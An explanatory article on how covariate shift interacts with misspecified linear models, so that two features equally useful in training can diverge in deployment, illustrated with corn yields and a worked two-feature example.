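# Why two features can look equally useful in training and differ sharply after the inputs shift

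## Input shift, model classes and what makes a feature useful

A predictive model estimates an outcome, such as the harvest from a field, from measured inputs called features. People who build such models usually choose which features to keep by checking how much each one improves predictions on the data they already have. This can go wrong when the model cannot represent the true shape of a relationship. The model then fits the relationship only over the range of inputs that the data cover, and two features that help equally in that range can differ sharply in usefulness once the inputs move outside it, even if the rule linking inputs to outcome stays the same.

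Corn is a convenient example because its response to heat has a well-documented bend. Schlenker and Roberts (2009), in *Nonlinear temperature effects indicate severe damages to U.S. crop yields*, matched county-level yields with fine-grained temperature records and found that corn yields rise with temperature up to 29°C and fall above that. Elsewhere, Roberts and Schlenker describe the rise as roughly linear and the fall as significantly steeper.

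A hypothetical forecaster works in a cool region where fields rarely pass 29°C. The forecaster records temperature and soil nitrogen, and fits a model that adds a fixed amount of yield for each extra degree and another for each extra unit of nitrogen. In this example, nitrogen really does add to yield at a steady rate, whatever the temperature, and both parts of the model are close to the truth in the cool region. Leaving out either feature makes the predictions worse by the same amount, so the two look equally useful.

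The forecaster then uses the model in a hot region, where corn responds to heat exactly as it did before but the temperatures are higher. The nitrogen term still correctly separates rich fields from poor ones. The temperature term keeps adding yield for every degree above 29°C, where the real crop loses yield, so the error grows with the heat. Far enough above 29°C, a model with no temperature term would predict better.

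### How inputs can shift

The training distribution is the distribution of inputs and outcomes on which someone fits a model, and the deployment distribution is the one on which they later use it. Write $X$ for the inputs and $Y$ for the outcome. Covariate shift ("covariate" is another word for feature) means that the distribution of the inputs changes while the distribution of the outcome given all the inputs stays the same:

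$$P_{\text{train}}(X) \neq P_{\text{deploy}}(X), \qquad P_{\text{train}}(Y \mid X) = P_{\text{deploy}}(Y \mid X).$$

This is the standard definition. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) illustrate it with an image classifier that is trained on photographs of dogs on grass and is later given a photograph of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. The right label is still "dog". The causes they list include biased sampling of the training data and environments that change over time.

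Input shift differs from two other kinds of shift. Under label shift, the mix of outcomes changes but the distribution of inputs for each outcome stays the same, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms don't change. A change in the outcome rule, the distribution of $Y$ given $X$, is often called concept shift. This can happen when farmers switch to a corn variety that tolerates more heat.

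Because covariate shift is defined given all the inputs, whether a change counts as covariate shift depends on what the forecaster recorded. In the corn case, yield given both temperature and nitrogen is the same in both regions, but yield given nitrogen alone differs because a field with a certain nitrogen level produces less corn in extreme heat. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about hospitals. A new measuring device can change how a recorded value relates to a patient's true state, so the average outcome at that value may also change even though the underlying biology has not.

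### Model classes, misspecification and R-squared

A model class is the set of functions that a learning method can choose from, for example all straight lines. With $p$ features, the linear model class contains every function of the form $\beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_p x_p$, and fitting means choosing the coefficients. "Linear" here means linear in the features. If the forecaster adds the square of temperature as a feature, the model is still linear, but its prediction can now curve with temperature.

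A model class is correctly specified if it contains the true relationship and misspecified if it does not. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) state this definition for the whole distribution of $Y$ given $X$ in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*. When success is measured by squared error, the class only needs to contain the function that gives the average outcome at each input, since that average is the best possible prediction. Misspecification is easy to miss. In the corn example, straight lines are nearly right below 29°C but badly wrong over the whole range, so a forecaster with data only from cool fields may see little sign of the problem.

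Mean squared error is the average of the squared difference between prediction and outcome. Its size depends on the units and on how variable the outcome is, which makes it hard to read on its own. R-squared puts it on a common scale by comparing it with the error of a forecaster who ignores every feature and always predicts the average outcome:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of } Y}.$$

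R-squared is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for predicting the average every time. Despite its name, it is negative when the model's mean squared error exceeds the variance of the outcome. A least-squares line with an intercept cannot have a negative R-squared on the data used to fit it, because a flat line at the average would then fit better, and least squares gives the line with the smallest squared error. Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample $R^2$*, contrast this in-sample range of 0 to 1 with the out-of-sample case, where R-squared has no lower limit and a value below 0 means that the average predicts better.

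A kept fit, meaning a model fitted in training and used unchanged in deployment, can predict worse than a flat line on the deployment data, because it was never compared with one there. If the outcome has a variance of 4 in deployment and the kept fit has a mean squared error of 6, its R-squared is 1 − 6/4 = −0.5. A refit is a model fitted afresh on deployment data. With unlimited data, its R-squared cannot fall below 0, because the flat line is one of the models that refitting can select.

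Hawinkel and colleagues use the average of the training outcomes as the baseline for the model. Their derivation assumes that outcomes have the same expected value in training and deployment, but these averages may differ after a shift. The formula above divides by the variance of the deployment outcomes, so it compares the model with the deployment average, which is the best constant prediction in deployment and therefore harder to beat than a differing training average.

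### What "useful" depends on

Whether temperature is a useful feature depends on four things: the distribution, the model class, the other features in the model, and whether the model is kept or refitted. An older definition by the AI researcher Pat Langley, which Quotewise reproduces, covers the first three. Langley calls a feature "incrementally useful" to a learning algorithm, relative to a data sample and a set of other features, if adding it makes the algorithm's result more accurate. The definition doesn't include the choice between keeping and refitting, because the algorithm learns afresh with and without the feature.

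The distribution matters because the best-fitting straight line depends on the range of temperatures across the fields. In the cool region, the line slopes upward and temperature helps predict yield. In a region with fields on both sides of 29°C, the rise and fall in yield can largely cancel, so the best line is nearly flat. Temperature is then almost useless in a linear model, although yields depend on it heavily.

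If the line is allowed to bend at 29°C, temperature becomes useful again on the same fields. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) builds this dependence on the model class into a definition of information. It measures the information in a feature by how much the feature lowers the smallest prediction loss achievable with a given set of allowed models. If every model is allowed, the measure equals Shannon's mutual information, the standard quantity in information theory. If the allowed models are linear, with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, it equals R-squared times the variance of the outcome, which is the drop in mean squared error. The paper gives the example of an encrypted message. In Shannon's sense the message carries as much information as the plain text, but a reader who cannot decrypt it can predict almost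 nothing from it. Decryption creates usable information, and so, to a lesser extent, does adding squared temperature to a linear model.

*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives two small examples of how a feature's usefulness depends on the other features. In the first, the outcome is whether two fair coin tosses differ. Either toss alone is useless for predicting the outcome, but the two together determine it completely. In the second, the outcome equals one feature exactly, and another feature is a noisy copy of that one. The copy predicts well by itself but adds nothing once the original is in the model.

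A feature can be useful if the model is refitted after the shift and harmful if the trained model is kept. In the hot region, a refitted line slopes downward, and temperature is a good predictor again. The line kept from training slopes upward, so using temperature makes its predictions worse. Xu and colleagues prove that their measure is never negative, because they require the allowed models to include ones that ignore the feature. A refitted model can ignore the feature in deployment, but a kept model still uses the weight it learned in training.

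Once these four things are fixed, a feature's usefulness is the amount by which it lowers mean squared error. A reversal occurs when two features switch order by usefulness between training and deployment, or when they are tied in training but not in deployment, as happened with temperature and nitrogen.

In practice people use several measures, and each one settles the four choices differently. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, a software package for computing such scores, define the first three of these:

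- Error with the feature alone: fit a model on that single feature and compare its error with the error of a model that has no features.
- Drop and refit: fit the model with all features, fit it again without the one in question, and take the rise in error. This is also known as leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO.
- Shuffling: keep the fitted model as it is, randomly reorder the feature's values across the data, and take the rise in error. This is also known as permutation importance.
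- Coefficient size: in a linear model, read the importance off the feature's estimated coefficient.

*Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) introduced drop and refit as a way to judge a variable by its effect on prediction when one treats the working model as misspecified. Coefficients are quicker to read, and *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) cites them as the reason linear regression is easy to interpret. But coefficients depend on units: switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit divides the temperature coefficient by 1.8 without changing any prediction. Analysts therefore usually rescale the features first, and the rescaling depends on how widely each feature varies in the data at hand.

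These measures can disagree without any shift. Ewald and colleagues fitted a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to 731 daily counts of bicycle rentals, with an R-squared of 0.90 on test data. Shuffling and drop-and-refit both put temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the records among the six most important features, but ranked those four differently. Burk and colleagues distinguish how much one fixed model relies on a feature from how much a learning algorithm relies on it when it can fit again. Shuffling a feature in a single fitted model measures the first, and dropping the feature and refitting comes closer to measuring the second.

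### Misspecification error is not overfitting

A negative R-squared on new data does not by itself show why a model failed, because overfitting can produce one without any shift in the inputs. Overfitting, the best-known reason models do poorly on new data, means that a model has picked up chance patterns in a limited sample. The failure in the hot region could easily be mistaken for it. Tipton (2026), in *Designing for Prediction*, derives how strong a relationship must be before ordinary least squares can be expected to beat the plain average on held-out cases. With 100 observations and 10 features, spread so that no observation sits far from the rest, the features must explain about 12% of the variance in the outcome; with 1,000 observations, about 1.2%. Below those levels the expected R-squared is negative, even when training and deployment data come from the same distribution.

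A fitted line can miss an outcome because the outcome is noisy, because even the best line is far from the true average at that input, or because the line fitted to a finite sample differs from the best one. More data from the training distribution reduces only the third kind of error. Data from a million more cool fields would give the corn forecaster a very precise estimate of the upward slope, but the forecasts for hot fields would be just as bad as before.

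Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* is an early statement of this point in the literature on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. The post appeared on the AI Alignment Forum around November 2018 in a series on value learning, which means inferring what people want, for instance by watching how an expert drives. People's values never appear in the data, so a model can match the observed behaviour and still be wrong about the values behind it. Steinhardt gives the example of fitting a straight line to more than enough data from part of a quadratic curve. Fitting to a different part of the curve could have given a very different line, and no line extrapolates well beyond the part it came from. Steinhardt calls this mis-specification error and says that it arises "because the best-performing model is different in different scenarios".

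One reader of the post objected that a correctly specified model can also predict badly under changed conditions if it has too little data. That seems right, so a failure after a shift does not prove misspecification. The same reader suggested distinguishing two cases more carefully: too little data, which can hurt any model, and plentiful data with too little variety, which on this view hurts only a misspecified model. The corn forecaster is in the second case. More varied data would not make a straight line correct, but they would show that the relationship is curved.

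Ge and colleagues study maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed outcomes most probable. For a linear model with normally distributed noise, this is the same as least squares. They prove that, for a broad range of correctly specified model classes under covariate shift, maximum likelihood on the training data alone, with no correction for the shift, is as good as any method can be, up to a constant factor. Its excess error in deployment shrinks in proportion to one over the number of training observations. The shift still makes the error larger at any given sample size when the training inputs provide little information about the parameters that matter in deployment, but enough data makes up for this.

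They show that this optimality is lost for misspecified classes. No single set of parameters is right everywhere, so they measure error against the best model in the class for the deployment distribution. Training may produce a different model, however much data is used. As Lin and colleagues note, the best linear approximation can change with the range or frequency of the inputs even when the relationship between inputs and outcome stays the same.

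## Why the best fit depends on where the data lie

The best linear fit on a distribution is the linear function with the smallest mean squared error there, given unlimited data. A formula for its coefficients shows how they depend on the input distribution, and why a shift in the inputs can change the fit when the true relationship is curved but not when it is linear.

### Deriving the coefficients

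Collect the features in a column vector $X = (1, X_1, \dots, X_p)'$, where the leading 1 gives the model an intercept and the prime marks a transpose. Write $\mu(x)$ for the true average outcome at input $x$, that is, $E[Y \mid X = x]$. The best coefficients $\beta$ minimise $E[(Y - \beta'X)^2]$. Setting the derivative with respect to each coefficient to zero gives

$$E[X(Y - \beta'X)] = 0.$$

In words, the errors of the best fit average zero and are uncorrelated with every feature. If they were correlated with one, a small change in its coefficient would lower the error further. Solving for $\beta$ gives

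$$\beta = E[XX']^{-1}E[XY] = E[XX']^{-1}E[X\mu(X)].$$

The second equality holds because the average of $Y$ over cases with the same input is $\mu(X)$. *Models as Approximations I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) uses this formula to define the coefficients without assuming that the true relationship is linear. *The Truth about Linear Regression* (Shalizi, 2024) likewise calls the use of a linear function "a choice, not a hypothesis". The formula requires that no feature is an exact linear combination of the others. For example, if a data set lists weight in both pounds and kilograms, many different coefficients give the same predictions.

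The input distribution enters the formula in two places. The matrix $E[XX']$ contains the average products of the features, so it depends on their means, spread and correlations. The vector $E[X\mu(X)]$ averages the true curve, multiplied by each feature, over the inputs that occur, so parts of the curve where no inputs fall contribute nothing. The rule linking inputs to outcome enters only through $\mu$, which stays the same under covariate shift, so any change in $\beta$ must come from the inputs. The amount of noise does not affect $\beta$, so more erratic yields in the hot region would not by themselves change the best fit.

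With a single feature, the slope reduces to

$$\text{slope} = \frac{\text{Cov}(X, \mu(X))}{\text{Var}(X)}.$$

Statisticians call this kind of fit a projection. If we measure the distance between two functions as the square root of their average squared difference over the inputs, the best linear fit is the linear function nearest to $\mu$. A different input distribution changes the distances, so a different linear function may be nearest.

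### Linear fit, nonlinearity and noise

Buja and colleagues split every outcome into three parts:

$$Y = \beta'X + \eta(X) + \varepsilon, \qquad \eta(X) = \mu(X) - \beta'X, \qquad \varepsilon = Y - \mu(X).$$

The nonlinearity $\eta$ is the gap between the true average outcome $\mu$ and the best linear fit. The noise $\varepsilon$ is the variation in outcomes around $\mu$, which would remain even if the forecaster knew $\mu$ exactly.

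Two quantities are orthogonal if their product averages zero. The nonlinearity is orthogonal to the constant 1 and to each feature, so it averages zero and has no linear trend left in it. It is generally not orthogonal to other functions of the inputs. When a straight line approximates a U-shaped curve, for example, the nonlinearity is positive at both ends and negative in the middle, so it is correlated with the square of the feature. The noise is orthogonal to every function of the inputs, including the nonlinearity, because it averages zero at each input. The mean squared error therefore splits cleanly:

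$$E[(Y - \beta'X)^2] = E[\eta(X)^2] + E[\varepsilon^2].$$

Berk, Buja and colleagues (2018), in *Assumption Lean Regression*, emphasise that these properties follow from the definitions and need no assumption about the data. They also point out that the properties are weak. The errors average zero overall, but the average error at a particular input $x$ is $\eta(x)$, which is usually not zero.

Under covariate shift, the noise still averages zero at every input, because the outcome rule has not changed. But the nonlinearity of a kept fit is orthogonal to the features only under the training distribution. In deployment it can have a nonzero average, which makes predictions too high or too low overall, and a trend, which makes them worse as a feature grows. The corn forecaster's errors in the hot region have both a nonzero average and a trend.

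### When the coefficients can change

*Models as Approximations I* shows (Proposition 4.1) that two distributions with the same $\mu$ can have different coefficients if and only if $\mu$ is nonlinear.

If $\mu(x) = \beta_0'x$ for some fixed $\beta_0$, then $\beta = \beta_0$ wherever the inputs lie. This is because $E[X\mu(X)] = E[XX']\beta_0$, and the inverse matrix in the formula for $\beta$ cancels $E[XX']$.

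For the other direction, Buja and colleagues construct the two distributions. With one feature, choose two inputs and give each a probability of one half. The best line passes through the curve at both inputs, because that line has no misfit. If the curve is not straight, some other pair of inputs gives a different line. On the curve $\mu(x) = x^2$, the inputs 0 and 1 give a slope of 1, and the inputs 1 and 2 give a slope of 3. With $p$ features, the same argument works with $p + 1$ inputs, chosen so that exactly one linear function matches the curve at all of them.

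Under the proposition, a shift can change the coefficients, but not every shift does. Corn yields rise almost linearly up to 29°C, so a move from fields at 15–20°C to fields at 20–25°C would barely affect the forecaster's line. If $x^2$ is one of the features, the curve $\mu(x) = x^2$ is linear in the features and the coefficients don't change. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, state that for any fixed list of functions of the inputs, the best coefficients are the same in training and deployment if $\mu$ is a weighted sum of those functions. Otherwise they can differ, and this is when weighting the training data towards the deployment inputs can help.

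### The square on an interval

Suppose $\mu(x) = x^2$ and the inputs are uniform on an interval from $a$ to $b$. Let $m = (a+b)/2$ be the midpoint and write $x = m + u$, so that $u$ is the distance from the midpoint. Then

$$x^2 = m^2 + 2mu + u^2.$$

The first two terms already form a straight line. Because $u$ is symmetric around zero, $u^2$ is uncorrelated with $u$, so the best line replaces $u^2$ with its average, $(b-a)^2/12$. The best slope is therefore $2m = a + b$.

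The nonlinearity is what remains of the last term, $u^2 - (b-a)^2/12$. Its average square is $(b-a)^4/180$, which depends on the width of the interval and not on its location. Without noise, the results for four intervals are:

| Inputs uniform on | Best line | Mean squared misfit | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | $x - 1/6$ | 0.0056 | 0.94 |
| [−1, 1] | $1/3$ | 0.089 | 0 |
| [1, 2] | $3x - 13/6$ | 0.0056 | 0.99 |
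| [−1, 2] | $x + 1/2$ | 0.45 | 0.63 |

On [−1, 1] the fall and the rise cancel exactly, as they nearly can for corn when temperatures lie on both sides of 29°C. The best-fit lines on [0, 1] and [−1, 2] have the same slope but different intercepts, so an analyst who compared only the slopes would miss the change.

The rule has a simple interpretation. Kunievsky (2025), in *Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World*, restates a 1996 theorem by Yitzhaki: with one feature, the best slope is a weighted average of the curve's local slopes. The weight at a point $t$ is

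$$w(t) = \frac{E[X - E[X] \mid X > t]\,P(X > t)}{\text{Var}(X)}.$$

The weights are never negative and add up to 1. They are largest at the mean of the inputs and fall to zero at the edges of the range. For uniform inputs the formula becomes $w(t) = 6(t-a)(b-t)/(b-a)^3$, which is symmetric about the midpoint. The local slope of $x^2$ at $t$ is $2t$, so its average under these weights is the slope at the midpoint, $a + b$.

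The theorem also explains the corn example. In cool fields every local slope is positive, so the best line must slope upward. The fall above 29°C receives no weight, however steep it is. With several features, a feature's coefficient is still a weighted average of local slopes if the feature's mean, given the other features, is a linear function of them. Otherwise, an additional term can enter.

### Why a narrow range looks straight

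A smooth curve is close to its tangent line near the point where they touch, because the gap between them grows only with the square of the distance from that point. Shalizi gives this as perhaps the best reason to hope that a linear model will work. The squared gap grows with the fourth power of the distance, which is the power found above for $x^2$. For that curve, halving the width of the interval divides the mean squared misfit by 16.

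The noise does not shrink with the range, so on a narrow range it hides the curve. Suppose the noise around $x^2$ has a variance of 0.05. The nonlinearity then accounts for 64% of the best line's mean squared error on [0, 2], 10% on [0, 1], and 0.7% on [0, 0.5]. An analyst with a moderate sample from the last interval would have little chance of noticing the curve, and little reason to care until the inputs moved. Buja and colleagues illustrate this with one curve over two input ranges. The misspecification is undetectable at realistic sample sizes over the narrow range but severe over the wide one. They add that every model, even in the most successful physical sciences, is acceptable only within a limited range.

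A line can have a high R-squared even when the best fit depends on where the inputs lie. Shalizi simulated outcomes equal to $\sqrt{x}$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, using three sets of 100 inputs. The fitted line had an R-squared of 0.92 for inputs spread evenly over [0, 1], 0.70 for inputs clustered around 0.5, and 0.77 for inputs spread over [2, 3]. A line fitted to all 300 points had the highest R-squared, 0.96, although it did not approximate the curve well anywhere. With unlimited data, the best slope would be 0.8 on [0, 1] and about 0.32 on [2, 3].

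A scatter plot can reveal both the bend and the change in inputs when there is only one feature, but both are harder to see when there are many. Each feature may stay within its old range while the combinations change. If heat does more damage on dry soil, a forecasting model trained on hot wet fields and cool dry ones has no data on the worst case, a hot dry field. Separate checks on temperature and moisture would show nothing unusual about that field. Buja and colleagues warn that such differences between input distributions may become undetectable.

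Checking the model's errors also becomes less informative when there are many features. Buja and colleagues cite a 1996 result by Mammen that, roughly, the errors of such a model tend to look as if they follow the assumed distribution, whatever their true distribution. Berk and colleagues consider diagnosis nearly impossible once there are more features than observations.

### Which shifts can hurt

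Some shifts are not dangerous even when the model is misspecified. *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions* (Wen, Yu and Greiner, 2014) illustrates three cases. In each, the model is a straight line and the inputs lie between −1.5 and 2.5.

In the first, the true relationship is a cubic curve, and no line fits it over the whole interval, though one fits reasonably well between −0.5 and 0.5. If the training data cover the whole interval but the deployment inputs fall only in that middle range, the line from training can be far worse there than a line refitted to those inputs.

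In the second case, the true relationship bends only slightly, and one line stays within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of it throughout the interval. (Here $\varepsilon$ is a fixed bound, not the noise.) Wherever the deployment inputs fall in that interval, the nonlinearity adds at most $\varepsilon^2$ to that line's mean squared error.

In the third case, the relationship is a straight line except at the single input 0. Wen and colleagues suggest a cancer patient whose tumour disappeared on its own as an example of such an input. The line gives the wrong prediction there, but this matters only if such patients make up much of the deployment population.

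The second case is not necessarily safe, because least squares may not choose the line that stays within $\varepsilon$. It minimises the average error in training, and a model can have a low average error if it is exact at common inputs but badly wrong at rare ones. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) proves that this can happen even with unlimited data.

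In a numerical version of their construction, the model class has only two members. Model A misses the true average by 0.05 at every input. Model B is exact on 99% of the training inputs and misses by 0.5 on the other 1%. Both have a mean squared misfit of 0.0025 in training, so the slightest improvement to B would make least squares prefer it. If deployment consists entirely of inputs from that 1%, A's misfit is still 0.0025 but B's is 0.25. B's misfit grows by a factor of 100, which is the importance weight of those inputs (their deployment density divided by their training density). Amortila and colleagues show that, up to a constant factor, the largest importance weight times $\varepsilon^2$ is the worst that least squares can do with unlimited data.

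Straight lines are less flexible than this pair of models, but they can fail in a similar way. Suppose the true function wiggles within $\varepsilon$ of a flat line, and the training inputs cover only a stretch where it rises. The fitted line then slopes upward, and its error grows with distance from the training range, even though the flat line is within $\varepsilon$ of the true function everywhere.

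A stronger condition rules out such failures. Wen and colleagues say that a model pointwise dominates its class if its expected loss at every input is no higher than that of any other model in the class. If such a model exists, no input shift can make another model in the class better, because the dominating model's average loss is no higher than the other's, however often each input occurs. In *Models as Approximations II*, Buja, Brown and colleagues (2016) similarly prove that if the same parameters minimise the expected loss at every input, they are the best parameters for every input distribution.

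For linear models and squared error, pointwise domination is equivalent to correct specification. At any one input, some linear function predicts the true average exactly, so a dominating function would have to do so at every input, and $\mu$ itself would have to be linear. For other classes, a dominating function can exist even when the class is misspecified. A class with only one model always has a dominating member, however bad that model is, so the condition guarantees only that nothing else in the class would do better.

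Wen and colleagues regard the condition as too strict to hold on real data, and base a practical test on a weaker condition that covers only a chosen set of shifts. Their second and third cases support using the weaker condition, because no line dominates in either case, yet many shifts would do little harm.

### What a coefficient or score describes

A feature's coefficient in a misspecified model depends partly on the inputs used to fit the model. Berk and colleagues give the example of an analyst who studies income and education among men and women in one industry. Suppose average income follows the same curve with education for both groups, but their education levels differ. Straight lines fitted to the two groups will have different slopes. The analyst may conclude that education pays off differently for men and women, when only the distribution of education differs.

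Scores such as R-squared depend on the inputs even when the model is correct. If $Y = cX + \varepsilon$, with noise independent of $X$, then

$$R^2 = \frac{c^2\,\text{Var}(X)}{c^2\,\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(\varepsilon)}.$$

With $c = 1$ and a noise variance of 1, R-squared is 0.5 when the feature has a variance of 1 and 0.9 when it has a variance of 9. Nitrogen could have the same effect per unit in two regions, yet be the most useful feature in the one with varied soils and nearly useless in the one where every field has about the same amount. Buja, Brown and colleagues note that the correlation between a feature and the outcome also depends on the input distribution, except in the trivial case where the average outcome does not depend on the feature.

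Correct specification still offers some protection. A kept fit that equals $\mu$ gives the best possible prediction at every input, so a feature in it can lose its usefulness after a covariate shift, but removing it cannot improve the predictions. Features in a misspecified kept fit can become harmful. Even before deployment, two analysts who use data from different regions can rank the same features differently without either making a mistake.

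## A worked example: a tie in training, a failure in deployment

Two features and one curve are enough to produce a reversal, in an example small enough to check by hand. The outcome is

$$y = x_1^2 + x_2,$$

with no noise. In training, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and uniform on [0, 1]. In deployment, $x_1$ is uniform on [−1, 1] and $x_2$ has the same distribution as before. The rule linking inputs to outcome does not change, so this is covariate shift. The model class is linear, and the analyst fits by least squares with unlimited data.

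Errors below are mean squared errors in units of 1/180, which makes all of them whole numbers.

### The training fit

When the inputs are uncorrelated, as Shalizi points out, a regression on several features breaks up into a separate one-feature regression for each. The slope on $x_1$ is therefore the slope of the best line through $x_1^2$ on [0, 1], which is 0 + 1 = 1. The slope on $x_2$ is also 1, because the outcome rises one for one with $x_2$. The intercept makes the average prediction equal the average outcome. That average is 1/3 + 1/2 = 5/6, while $x_1 + x_2$ averages 1, so the intercept is −1/6:

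$$\hat{y} = -\tfrac{1}{6} + x_1 + x_2.$$

Fitting without $x_2$ gives the line $1/3 + x_1$, and fitting without $x_1$ gives $1/3 + x_2$. With no features, the best prediction is 5/6.

Three quantities determine the errors of these models. The variance of $x_1^2$ is 1/5 − 1/9, or 16 units. The variance of $x_2$ is 1/12, or 15 units. The best line through $x_1^2$ on [0, 1] has a mean squared misfit of 1 unit. Because the features are independent, the contributions add up:

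- The constant misses all the variation in both terms, so its error is 16 + 15 = 31.
- The model with $x_1$ only misses the bend in $x_1^2$ and all of $x_2$, so its error is 1 + 15 = 16.
- The model with $x_2$ only misses all of $x_1^2$, so its error is 16.
- The model with both features misses only the bend, so its error is 1.

The two features tie because the line captures 15 of the 16 units of variation in $x_1^2$, and $x_2$ also contributes 15 units.

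The two features tie on all four common measures of usefulness. Either feature alone lowers the error from 31 to 16. Dropping either one from the full model and refitting raises the error from 1 to 16. Shuffling either one raises it from 1 to 31. Their coefficients are equal, and standardizing the features keeps them equal because both have the same spread. The full model has an R-squared of 0.97, so these summaries would give an analyst no reason to doubt the model.

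### After the shift

The table gives the error of each model, with R-squared in brackets.

| Model | Training | Deployment, kept fit | Deployment, refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 31 (0) | 31 (0) | 31 (0) |
| $x_1$ only | 16 (0.48) | 136 (−3.39) | 31 (0) |
| $x_2$ only | 16 (0.48) | 16 (0.48) | 16 (0.48) |
| Both | 1 (0.97) | 121 (−2.90) | 16 (0.48) |

The model with both features has the lowest error of the four in training, but in deployment its error is more than seven times that of the model with $x_2$ alone and almost four times that of the constant model.

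To derive the 121, take the gap between $x_1^2$ and the part of the fit that stands in for it, $x_1 - 1/6$. This gap equals $(x_1^2 - 1/3) - x_1 + 1/2$. On [−1, 1], both $x_1^2 - 1/3$ and $x_1$ average zero, and they are uncorrelated because the interval is symmetric. The mean square of the gap is therefore a sum of three terms:

$$E\left[\left(x_1^2 - x_1 + \tfrac{1}{6}\right)^2\right] = \text{Var}(x_1^2) + \text{Var}(x_1) + \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{16 + 60 + 45}{180}.$$

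Any straight line in $x_1$ would leave the 16, because the fall and rise of the curve cancel on this range. The 60 comes from using a slope of 1 where the best slope is 0. The 45 arises because the predictions are now too low by 1/2 on average. Correcting that average would still leave an error of 76, more than twice that of the constant. The model that uses only $x_1$ has the same three terms plus 15 for the missing $x_2$, which gives 136.

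The errors are largest at the far end of the new range. At $x_1 = -1$ and $x_2 = 0$, the outcome is 1, but the kept fit predicts −7/6, a negative value that the outcome can never take.

The shift does not affect the model with $x_2$ only, for a reason particular to this example. Changing the sign of $x_1$ does not change its square, so $x_1^2$ has the same distribution on [−1, 1] as on [0, 1]. The distribution of the outcome therefore stays the same, including its average and its variance of 31 units. A team that monitored only the outcomes would not detect the shift. R-squared also has the same baseline in training and deployment, whichever average the analyst uses.

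Refitting removes most of the added error. The best line through $x_1^2$ on [−1, 1] is flat, so the refit gives $x_1$ a coefficient of 0 and predicts exactly as well as $x_2$ alone. An analyst who compared the two fits would see the coefficient on $x_1$ fall from 1 to 0 and might wrongly conclude that $x_1$ no longer affects the outcome. This is the same mistake as in the education and income example from Berk and colleagues, where only the inputs differ between the two groups.

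Shuffling the feature is misleading on the deployment data. The kept fit's error stays at 121, because $x_1$ and $x_1^2$ are uncorrelated there and the shuffled values are no worse than the real ones. The feature therefore scores zero, even though switching to the model without it would lower the error by 105.

### How much of a shift it takes

Half of the deployment cases in the example have a negative $x_1$, but far fewer would be enough to make including $x_1$ harmful. Suppose that a share $p$ of the cases have $x_1$ spread evenly over [−1, 0] and the rest have it spread evenly over [0, 1]. The training fit with both features, left unchanged, has an error of 241 on [−1, 0] and 1 on [0, 1], so its overall error is $1 + 240p$. The fit with $x_2$ alone has an error of 16 for any $p$. The two errors are equal at $p = 1/16$, so the analyst would do better without $x_1$ once more than about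 6% of the cases have a negative $x_1$. Once more than one in eight do, even the constant predicts better than the fit with both features.

The direction of the shift matters as well. Suppose $x_1$ moves to [1, 2] instead. The kept fit again has an error of 241, since the line falls short of the curve by the same amounts on [1, 2] as on [−1, 0]. But the model with $x_2$ only now does much worse, with an error of 856, because it predicts as if $x_1^2$ still averaged 1/3 when the average has risen to 7/3. Including $x_1$ lowers the error by 615, while including $x_2$ lowers it by only 15, so the tie breaks in favour of $x_1$. The line is badly wrong on [1, 2], but it rises where the outcome rises, so it does much better than a model that ignores $x_1$. A large error in a kept fit therefore does not show that a feature has become harmful, and the analyst has to compare it with the error of the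 model that lacks the feature.

### Adding the square to the model class

To check that the straight line caused the reversal, give the model $x_1^2$ as an extra feature wherever it has $x_1$. The class now contains the true relationship. The training fit puts a coefficient of 1 on $x_1^2$, a coefficient of 1 on $x_2$ and nothing on $x_1$ itself. The errors become:

| Model | Training | Deployment, kept fit |
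|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ and $x_1^2$ | 15 | 15 |
| $x_2$ only | 16 | 16 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |

Refitting in deployment would not change any of these numbers. The tie and the reversal are gone, because $x_1$ is now slightly more useful than $x_2$ in both training and deployment.

Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, give a general rule that explains these figures. They measure an input's importance by its Shapley value, which economists use to divide a team's output among its members. Here the output is the share of the outcome's variance that the best possible predictor can explain. An input's value is the extra variance it explains when added to the inputs before it, averaged over all possible orders. If the inputs are independent and their contributions add up, each input's value is the variance of its own term, which is 16 units for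 $x_1$ and 15 for $x_2$ under both distributions.

After the shift, $x_1$ was as informative as before, but it no longer worked with a linear model. In Xu and colleagues' terms, the usable information in $x_1$ is zero for a linear model fitted in deployment and 16 units once the analyst squares $x_1$.

Zhao and Williamson (2026), in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, draw the same distinction between two kinds of importance. Intrinsic importance is the rise in error when the best possible predictor loses a feature, so it belongs to the population. Extrinsic importance is the corresponding rise for a particular fitted model. Define a model's misfit as its mean squared distance from the best possible prediction with the same features. For squared error, Zhao and Williamson show that

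$$\text{extrinsic} = \text{intrinsic} + \text{misfit without the feature} - \text{misfit with it}.$$

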